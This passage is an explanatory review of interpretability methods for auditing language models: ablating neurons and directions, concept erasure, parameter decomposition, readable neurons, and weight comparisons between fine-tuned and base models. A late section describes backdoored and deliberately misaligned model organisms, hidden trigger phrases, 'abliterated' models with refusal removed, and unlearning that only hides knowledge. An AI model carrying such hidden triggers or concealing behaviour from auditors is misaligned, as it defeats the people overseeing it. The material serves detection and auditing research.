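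Measurement error is at least as likely an explanation, because most of the terms in each sum are below the floor. Random errors partly cancel when added, but the total from a small error shared by every measurement grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Suppose that removing a group of 100 neurons raises the loss by 0.0002, while the single effects add up to −0.002. A constant error of −0.000022 in each of the 100 single measurements, about a fifth of the floor, would explain the whole gap even if the true effects were additive. Random errors would also have made some of the 50 sums positive, but all of them are negative, which suggests a shared cause.

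The method for scoring neurons is a further source of error. Mishra lists it as attribution patching, which estimates each neuron's effect from gradients. Its ranking correlated at only 0.65 with the ranking from real ablations, below the study's own standard for single neurons. The sums therefore deserve little weight. The joint effects are more reliable because each depends on one measurement instead of a hundred. An auditor could check for a shared error by running a sham perturbation for each neuron and summing those results too.

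### Removing a direction

Another way to get a measurable effect is to remove a concept's direction, which takes the concept out of many units at once. Let **h** be the list of activations, **v** a direction scaled to length 1 and **h**·**v** the reading along it. Projecting out the direction means subtracting that reading from the activations:

**h**′ = **h** − (**h**·**v**)**v**

Suppose three units have activations (3, 1, 1) and the concept's direction is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The concept's reading is the dot product of the two, 2 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 3. Subtracting three times the direction, (2, 2, 1), leaves activations of (1, −1, 0), and the new reading is 2/3 − 2/3 + 0 = 0. Suppose also that the network computes the reading for a second concept as the first activation minus the second.

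| Removed | Activations left | Reading of the concept | Reading of the second concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 1, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Unit 1 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| Unit 2 | (3, 0, 1) | 2.33 | 3 |
| Unit 3 | (3, 1, 0) | 2.67 | 2 |
| The direction | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 2 |

If the network answers "yes" whenever the concept's reading exceeds 0.5, removing any one unit leaves the answer unchanged, but removing the concept's direction changes it. Removing that direction doesn't affect the second concept, because the two directions are at right angles. If they overlapped, as in superposition, removing one would change the reading of the other.

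*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) compares removing units with removing directions in a language model with 125 million parameters. Part of each feed-forward block consists of units that combine two signals as "*A* and *B*" or "*A* and not *B*", so some of them are easy to interpret. One unit in the first layer separates frequent function words, such as "the", from content words, such as names. Removing this unit changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Projecting the direction for the same distinction out of the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as projecting out a random direction of the same length, with more of the increase at function words. For a unit that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

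Oskin concludes that training spreads each feature over many units, so testing units one at a time understates the feature's importance. The large ratios support this, but they do not show how much damage the removals did. A random direction usually captures little of a layer's activity, so even 148 times the effect of removing one could be modest. A stricter control is a random direction along which the activations vary about as much as along the concept's direction. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, used this control in small networks and found that removing such directions took away at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance.

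Removing a direction at one layer may also fail because later layers can write it back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore projects a direction out at all 80 layers of a large language model. In two tests of 50 responses each, this reduced the number that the paper classes as derailed from 21 to 9 and from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed. The direction thus accounted for much, but not all, of the behaviour.

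### When one direction is not enough

Researchers often find a concept's direction by training a probe and taking the direction it uses. Jiang shows why removing that direction may leave the concept in place. Suppose two units both hold the value *y*, so the activations are (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads only the first unit. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read *y* from the second unit. If later layers also use the second unit, removing the direction doesn't change the output, as with the redundant neurons in earlier sections.

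This happened when Jiang removed a probe's direction from small networks trained to track patterns such as whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A new probe trained on what was left was almost always about as accurate as the old one. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) gives a similar result for a recurrent network that reports either the motion or the colour of a display. Removing any one informative direction from that network changed its accuracy by less than 0.5%.

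Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had already developed a method for removing a concept more thoroughly, called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the concept.
2. Project out the direction that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

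Before the procedure was applied to gender in word embeddings, a linear classifier could tell words associated with men from words associated with women without error. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%.

When Jiang used this method inside running networks, some conclusions reversed, and the networks turned out to depend on the concept. On two of the three pattern-tracking tasks, removing one direction had reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing every direction that the procedure found reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%.

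These removals were large, however, typically 66 to 100 of a layer's 128 directions. On the third task, which tracks how deeply brackets are nested, removing 100 random directions was also very damaging, so Jiang compared removals of 32 directions. The transformer lost 83% of its accuracy above chance when the procedure chose the directions and 4% when they were random. In one network, removing 23 directions left a new probe close to chance but did not affect performance. That network may have carried the concept in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

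### Erasing a concept with fewer directions

*LEACE* (2023) proves that a concept can be hidden from linear classifiers by removing far fewer directions. Its main theorem is that a linear classifier trained with a standard loss can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activations are the same for every class. Removing the directions along which the class averages differ is therefore enough. In the two-unit example, the averages differ along (1, 1), and projecting out that single direction removes the concept by turning (*y*, *y*) into (0, 0).

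The LEACE method first subtracts the overall average and rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. It then finds the part that correlates with the concept, undoes the rescaling and subtracts that part from the original activations. This changes the activations less, on average, than any other linear method that equalizes the class averages. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE reduces to ordinary projection along the difference between class averages when the activations already average zero and vary equally in every direction. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single ordinary projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and disturbed other information less.

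The choice of removal method can change the conclusion. *LEACE* tests both methods on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, in the language model BERT. The iterative method removed 360 directions without fully hiding the concept, and did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 directions and did the most damage at layer 11. Some of the iterative method's damage probably came from removing other information. The same may be true of Jiang's results, because the random directions used for comparison match the removed directions in number but not necessarily in how much activity they carry.

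LEACE can also erase a concept at every layer in turn. Erasing part-of-speech information this way raised the loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69, and an older, less precise erasure method raised it to 3.24. The model evidently depends on part-of-speech information, but less than the older method's result would suggest.

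Both LEACE and iterative projection guarantee protection only against linear classifiers. After the 35 rounds of iterative projection on word embeddings, a small ReLU network could still identify gender with 85.0% accuracy. Suppose an activation is 1 or −1 equally often when a concept is present, and 0 when it is absent. The averages are equal, so LEACE changes nothing, but two ReLU neurons can compute the size of the activation and recover the concept. The guarantee also covers only the data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that a classifier may be unable to detect gender across all professions but still detect it among nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same distinction for LEACE.

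The main limitation for an auditor is that both methods need examples labelled for the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues used lists of thousands of words, and the LLaMA experiment relied on a program that labels parts of speech. These methods can test whether a model uses a concept the auditor already suspects, but they cannot find one nobody has thought to label.

### Removing weight components in any combination

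Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, search for meaningful parts without labels, by dividing up the model's weights. Their method, a form of parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents, plus a small remainder:

*W* ≈ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads the activations along one direction, **v**, and writes the result along another, **u**. A direction can involve many units, so a subcomponent can cover a computation spread over several neurons or heads. In the attention layers studied, most subcomponents spanned more than one head.

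A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in the text, from 0 (it can be fully or partly switched off) to 1 (it must stay on). Training favours decompositions in which few subcomponents are important at a time and switching off any combination of the unimportant ones leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

This is stricter than removing unimportant parts one by one or all together. Removing parts one by one would make both parts of the redundant pair max(*A*, *B*) look unimportant, and removing them together would do the same for the cancelling pair *A* − *B*. If every combination has to be harmless, the method must count both cancelling parts as important, but it needs to count only one of the redundant parts, since the other is then safe to remove. Its list of important parts can therefore still leave out a spare copy.

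The web version of the paper uses a fake decomposition to show why removing everything unimportant at once is too weak a test. Someone could invent a separate component for each text that reproduces the model's output on that text alone. With all the other components off, every prediction would match the model's, but the components would be a lookup table and reveal nothing about how the model works. The stricter rule excludes this decomposition because switching some of the other components back on would disturb the output.

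The difference also appeared in a real model. One search for the subcomponents that predict a closing angle bracket found 14 that made the right prediction with the rest switched off. These 14 failed completely when a program could switch unimportant subcomponents back on in the most damaging combination.

The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 67 million parameters and about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 are important at any one position. That leaves too many combinations of subcomponents to test them all. An earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tested random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues also use an optimization program, the adversary, that searches for the most harmful combinations.

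Their decomposition only partly meets the strict standard. Turning off random combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level it had first reached after about 27% of its training. Some combinations matter much more. With adversarial search, the KL divergence from the original predictions reached 0.83 after 20 steps, already above the threshold Shilov and colleagues use for counting a behaviour as destroyed, and 40.2 after 320 steps.

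Complete robustness may be the wrong goal, however, because tiny effects can add up here too. Suppose 9,800 unimportant subcomponents each shift a score by 0.001, half upwards and half downwards. With all of them on, the shifts cancel. An adversary that switches off only those that lower the score would raise it by 4.9, although none of them does anything useful. The researchers have not settled how much robustness to require, and suggest considering which removals someone would realistically make.

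The method may also struggle to separate computations that a model uses at every position in every text, according to a comment in an online discussion of the paper. It finds the subcomponents without labels, but someone still has to work out which concept, if any, each one carries.

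## Readable neurons and the search for hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models

Researchers began studying directions and weight components partly because they had given up on interpreting neurons. In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up too soon. A neuron is readable, as the term is used here, if a short description predicts when it is active or what it adds to the output. If most neurons are readable, an auditor could look through them for unwanted behaviour without first finding an input that produces it.

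### The earlier case against neurons

In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* summarized the common view that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image classifier responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

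Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for better units with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, few of them active at once. They decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which represent things such as DNA sequences and legal language. A human evaluator rated the features much more interpretable than the neurons, without knowing which were which.

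A sparse autoencoder only approximates the network it describes, and the part it fails to reproduce has no interpretation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the original neurons could describe the network as well as a sparse autoencoder does.

### Circuits of 100 to 200 neurons

Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the margin *m* between the two verbs measures how strongly it does. Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons by attribution score, took the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and judged it by two ratios:

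faithfulness = (*m*(only the circuit on) − *m*(all off)) / (*m*(intact) − *m*(all off))

completeness = (*m*(circuit off) − *m*(all off)) / (*m*(intact) − *m*(all off))

"Off" means held at the average activation. Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and completeness tests whether it is necessary. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. For example, suppose the margin is 5 in the intact model, 1 with everything off, 4.8 with only the circuit on and 1.2 with only the circuit off. The faithfulness is then (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95, and the completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05.

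About 100 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 brought both ratios close to their ideal values. Circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they usually measured the output channels of an MLP block instead of its neurons. One neuron can write to thousands of channels, so a computation that needs few neurons can seem to need many channels. Measuring the neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

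The other reason was the attribution score. Llama's neurons use an activation function called SiLU, which multiplies its input *x* by a number σ(*x*) between 0 and 1. At *x* = 2, σ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The gradient there is 1.09, so an ordinary gradient estimate predicts that setting *x* to 0 would lower the output by 2.18. RelP, the method Arora and colleagues used, treats σ as fixed at 0.88 and correctly predicts a drop of 1.76. RelP is still an approximation over a whole network, but it found smaller circuits than an older method and needed one gradient calculation instead of ten.

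These results concern groups of neurons, and an auditor who removed the 200 one at a time might still flag none. But some steps of a computation depend on far fewer neurons. Arora and colleagues studied questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

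### The claim that networks are "already clean"

A small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody can interpret. Cammarata argues that most neurons can be interpreted, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for those that seemed uninterpretable. Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so the earlier examples of them did not prove that it occurs. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that superposition among neurons always makes some of them polysemantic. A network with hardly any polysemantic neurons would therefore be evidence against superposition among its neurons.

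Researchers first studied many of these questions in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car. If lack of room caused superposition, the small versions should have packed unrelated concepts together instead.

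Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and others had originally thought the network stored the car feature across these neurons for later layers to recover. On re-examination, no later neuron read that combination.

For language models the evidence is more preliminary. In many current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations change the stream in opposite directions. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.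 In 2023, an automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI classed only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most lenient measure.

The number of jobs a neuron has depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later in training "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Raters could disagree about whether this is one job that grew or two jobs. The count also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the rater ignores it. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to steam engines and to voyages in general. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the 90% as a rough guide.

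*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides counter-evidence from another image classifier, AlexNet. It compares the network's neurons with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The neurons explained less of what the network does and were harder for people to understand. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata's argument about outdated architectures might explain this result too, but nobody has shown that it does.

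### Keeping only the strongest activations

Tigges and colleagues tested the claim more systematically in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer divides most of its neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons per layer in total. Setting all but the 320 with the strongest activations (about 7.8%) to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

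This test removes thousands of neurons together, so it avoids the main weakness of a single-unit audit. It switches off any spare copies among the weakly active neurons at the same time, so one cannot compensate for the loss of another. But the 7.8% differs from token to token, so the result does not mean the model could do without the other neurons altogether.

The average rise in loss can also hide damage concentrated on a few tokens. If a model's loss is 2 nats, a 2.9% rise is 0.058 nats per token. A rise of 5.8 nats on one token in a hundred and none elsewhere would give the same average, but it would cut the probability of the correct token in those cases by a factor of about 330. An auditor looking for rare behaviour would need to know how the damage is distributed.

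Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A language model used it to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the damage that ablating the neuron causes, measured against the most that such a replacement could recover.
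- A language model used it to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the easiest, because random text is seldom about anything close to a neuron's subject. The description "Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from random text even if the neuron responded to every American state. The second test is more informative for an auditor, because it checks the description against the neuron's effect on the model. It covers strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues found have most of the influence. They also found that most neurons have either one function or one that accounts for nearly all their effect, although some are truly polysemantic.

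### A smaller share but a larger number

The 7.8% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applies the same rule to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons each model must keep per token for loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The table gives the results for the dense models, which have no experts.

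| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every model family, the share of neurons needed falls with size while the number rises. In Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the larger model has 36 times as many neurons. Larger models are therefore "cleaner" only when measured by share. The number matters more to someone who has to inspect the neurons behind a prediction.

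These counts are larger than the 200 neurons in the verb circuit, or the six that promote vowels after "an", but they measure something different. Arora and colleagues needed to preserve only the margin between two forms of a verb. The test on 23 models has to preserve the probability of whatever word comes next, in any text, which depends on everything the model has learned about grammar, topic and style. The test also selects neurons by the strength of their activations and ignores the size of their output vectors, so a better selection method might need fewer neurons.

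According to the reply, the figure may also not be typical of the model that Tigges and colleagues used. That model has a shared expert, a group of neurons active on every token, which they left untouched. If those neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly computer code to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialize in code because they receive little else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not hold for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token being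 processed. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model.

### Dependence on the texts examined

These measurements all also depend on the texts the researchers used. A neuron that is active for Colorado in ordinary web pages might do something else in text unlike the sample. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) makes this objection and lists the kinds of text on which the claims most need testing, including random gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The post also proposes a minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

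The objection matters most for safety, because auditors are often looking for behaviour that ordinary text does not bring out. The neuron descriptions can still be correct for ordinary text. Switching to learned features or directions would not remove the problem, because they also have to be fitted or interpreted on some sample of text.

Plausible descriptions can be misleading even on the right texts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), is named after a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon because the researchers did not correct for the number of places they had looked. Méloux and colleagues note that several interpretability methods, including some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. They recommend testing each explanation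 against explicit alternatives. For neurons, one alternative is that any direction through the same activations would look just as meaningful, and Tigges and colleagues included random directions as baselines.

### Facts spread over readable neurons

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, defend neurons by describing what each one adds to the model's output, whereas most earlier work described the texts that activate it. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so only the size and sign of its contribution vary between texts. A neuron active in two unrelated texts may therefore be adding the same thing in both.

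For example, one neuron contributes "John" to the names of both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of the texts that activate it does not mention "John".

To read an output vector, they use a tool called the J-lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives its definition. For an output vector **w** in a given layer, the scores of all possible tokens are

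*U* · norm(*J***w**)

Here *J* is a matrix that describes how a small change in the residual stream at that layer alters the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over many texts. "Norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and *U* turns the result into one score per token. The highest-scoring tokens are the neuron's label.

If a push along **w** raises the score of "John" by 0.6 in half of all texts and by 0.2 in the rest, the average is 0.4 and "John" will probably appear in the label. If the push raises the score by 0.6 in half of the texts and lowers it by 0.6 in the rest, the average is zero, and the label misses an effect present in every text. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), which works out the mathematics of the J-lens, also calls the lens approximate because it includes only the first-order effect of a change.

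With these labels, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. An auditor can therefore compare neurons from different layers without translating between the layers.

They then traced how models recall facts by reading what the neurons contribute and switching neurons off. A model recalls a fact through several paths, which fits their finding that changing only a few neurons rarely makes the answer wrong. They call such facts distributed but readable, because a person can follow the paths by reading the labels of the neurons along them.

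### Readable does not mean necessary

Descriptions and ablations can therefore give opposite impressions of the same neuron. Suppose eight clearly labelled neurons each add 1 to the score of the right name, which leads the next name by 5. Removing any one of them reduces the lead to 4, and the answer changes only after six are removed. An auditor who ablates single neurons and records only the answer would miss all eight, even though reading their labels would identify them as relevant.

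Ablating units that are hard to read can also have large effects, as it did for the neurons with a steady signal in Yavuz's capital-city experiment and the nodes without an obvious meaning in Drori's sparse models. An auditor who looked only for readable neurons could miss both.

A neuron's label describes what it tends to contribute, while ablating the neuron tests whether the behaviour depends on that contribution. Some of the 2026 disagreement comes from treating one as evidence for the other. Knowing that most neurons have one clear function does little to establish how many of them represent a given concept. A concept can survive the removal of any one neuron even if every neuron representing it is readable.

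### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Readable neurons are most useful to an auditor who does not know what to look for. Demand for such methods is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to decompose whole models to work that could help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor by reading their output.

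Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, first tested neurons on simpler tasks. They chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions and J-lens labels. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Using the neurons required no additional training or labelled examples.

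For auditing, Shone and Dunlap studied fine-tuned models, which developers make by training a base model further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart at the same place in the base model. An auditor can compare the two models and look for neurons that have changed. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so a label from the base model can often help explain what has changed.

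Comparing the two models' weights can reveal a hidden behaviour even if it never appears. Suppose a neuron's activation is a weighted sum of three signals, for ships, storms and a secret code phrase. Its weights are (1, 0.5, 0) in the base model and (1, 0.5, 3) after fine-tuning. On any text without the code phrase, the third signal is 0, so both versions of the neuron behave identically. Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned ones gives (0, 0, 3), which exposes the new connection to the code phrase.

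Shone and Dunlap tested this approach on models that researchers had deliberately trained to have a known flaw, which the field calls model organisms. The flaws were of three kinds:

- A backdoor makes a model behave normally until the input contains a particular trigger.
- In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations.
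- In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that another model wrote, although the text seems to have nothing to do with the trait.

Researchers searched for the neurons behind each trained behaviour in fine-tuned models and built auditing methods that use the models' weights. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

Model organisms may be easier to audit than models with accidental or well-concealed flaws, because narrow training can leave strong traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of random web text, averaging the differences between their activations on the first few tokens. For many model organisms, these averages were enough for an AI agent to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. An auditing method that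 finds such strong traces might still miss a behaviour if a developer had mixed examples of it into a large and varied training set.

Comparing neurons also has inherent blind spots. It shows no difference for a behaviour that the base model already had. A change in the attention heads can alter what a model does without altering any neuron's weights. Fine-tuning can also spread a change across so many neurons that no single one stands out, so the problem of distributed encodings also applies to the difference between two models.

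The same post examines unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. If a model fails a test of the knowledge, that is therefore only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

### Searching by ablation alone

An ablation search needs no base model, so an auditor can use it even when the developer has not released one. But it can detect a hidden behaviour only on inputs that produce it. In the example with the code phrase, removing the neuron on ordinary text has the same effect before and after fine-tuning. The auditor would see only the neuron's role in text about ships and storms, no matter how many neurons the search removed at once.

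Guessing the trigger is usually impractical. A three-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000, for example, could be any of 10¹⁵ sequences. An ablation search is better suited to emergent misalignment, where the bad behaviour appears in many situations and the auditor can provoke it with ordinary questions.

Experiments with directions run into the same obstacle. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by pushing the models' activations along a direction. A direction built from six general questions, which earlier work had used to detect backdoored models, did no better than random directions. One built from the trigger worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor would not know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage such a push does to a model's written answers.

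The motivating case is also hard to audit by comparison with the base model. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction that makes them refuse requests. They differ from their originals by design, so an auditor who compares weights would find changes whether or not someone had also planted a backdoor. The auditor would have to use the labels of the changed neurons to tell a backdoor from the removal of refusal.

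Some tools work without comparing models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. When AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The method describes the residual stream as a whole, so it doesn't matter whether a concept occupies one neuron or a thousand. However, it requires training two additional language models, and a fluent description does not show that the model uses the information described.

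Ablation remains useful after a comparison has produced a list of suspect neurons and a guess about what triggers them. The auditor can remove the whole group, or restore its neurons' base-model weights, and then run the suspected trigger. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on the changes in that group. If it continues, the neurons may have changed without causing it, or other parts of the model may be able to produce it without them.

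## Searching for groups of units: methods and their cost

An auditor who has no list of suspect units has to search for them, and removing one unit at a time can miss any concept for which the remaining units compensate for the one removed. Removing groups of units could reveal such a concept, but a large model has far too many groups to test them all. Every practical method tests only a small selection of groups, and what it can find depends on how it chooses them.

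### Counting the groups

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. From *n* units, an auditor can form about *n*ᵏ/*k*! groups of *k* units when *k* is small, where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. The table shows how long it would take to test every group on a single prompt.

| Neurons removed together | Possible groups | Time at 1,000 tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 458,752 | 8 minutes |
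| 2 | 1.05 × 10¹¹ | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 510,000 years |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10²⁰ years |

With 1,000 times as much hardware, testing every pair would take about a day, but testing every group of six would still take about 30 million times the age of the universe. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution* that a complete account of how *n* units combine needs 2ⁿ runs of the model, one for each subset. Shilov and colleagues could test all 64 combinations of the six neurons for "an" only because they had already found the group.

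### Why large random groups do not help

Removing many units at once takes fewer trials to include a whole group, but the results are hard to interpret. A random half of the neurons contains all six members of a given group with probability (1/2)⁶, or about once in 64 draws. Each draw also removes about 229,000 other neurons, which disrupts everything else the model does. If the behaviour disappears, the auditor can't tell whether removing the six neurons contributed.

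Networks can fail well before they lose half their units. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) removed filters (the units of a convolutional network) from the image classifier Inception-v3 in random order. Removing about 10% of the filters was enough to break the network.

Smaller random groups do less damage but rarely include the whole group being sought. A random 10% of the neurons contains six given neurons once in a million draws, and a random 1% contains them once in a trillion. The odds are better if removing part of the group is enough to show an effect. Removing three of the neurons for "an" had a clear effect, and a random 1% contains those three once in a million draws.

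### Ranking units by attribution score

The usual shortcut is to rank all units by attribution score and test subsets of the top few. The top 20 units form 38,760 groups of six and about a million subsets of any size, which a computer can test in minutes at the speed assumed above. In the form given by *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the score is

(*a* − *a*′) × gradient

where *a* is the unit's activation and *a*′ is the replacement value. *SAGE* (2024) explains why this is cheap: two ordinary runs of the model and one gradient calculation provide scores for every connection at once.

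The estimates can be poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that they explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects of patching individual connections (*R*² = 0.27). *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a negative correlation at the end of training, so larger estimates tended to go with smaller measured effects.

More accurate estimates would not solve the problem of redundancy, because the true effect of removing one of two perfect substitutes is zero.

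### Zero gradients under a cap

The shortcut can fail completely, as it does in the small network with spare capacity. The network's 16 units each supply 0.125, for a total of 2, but its output is capped at 1. A slight change to any unit moves the total to, say, 1.99 or 2.01, and the output stays at 1. The gradient and the attribution score are therefore zero for every unit. Units that the network never uses also score zero, so the ranking cannot distinguish them from the 16.

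Attention heads can cause the same problem. A head divides its attention among words, in shares that sum to 1. Suppose there are two words and one scores 7 higher than the other, which gives it a share of 1/(1 + e⁻⁷), or 99.9%. An ablation that erases the difference lowers that share to 50%, a drop of 0.499. The gradient at the starting point is 0.0009, so the estimated drop is 7 × 0.0009, or about 0.006. *AtP* (2024) found many units with large effects that gradient estimates had ranked low for this reason. It corrects this by calculating the real change in the attention shares and using the gradient only for the steps that follow.

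Integrated gradients, a more general remedy, averages the gradient over a series of steps between the replacement values and the real activations. In the example, suppose all 16 activations grow together from zero to full size. The gradient for each unit is 1 during the first half of the path, while the total is below 1, and 0 during the second half, when the cap applies, so it averages 0.5. Each unit's score is its activation times this average, 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625. The 16 scores sum to 1, the full output.

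This works only if the units change together. If one unit grows from zero while the other 15 stay at full size, the total rises from 1.875 to 2 and never falls below the cap. The score is then zero again, like the effect of removing that unit alone.

An auditor can also remove some units before calculating ordinary gradients. Removing nine of the 16 reduces the total to 0.875, and each remaining unit then has a gradient of 1.

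| Method | Score of each of the 16 units | Score of an unused unit |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient in the intact network | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, one unit varied at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, all units varied together | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Gradient after removing nine of the 16 | 0.125 for the seven that remain | 0 |

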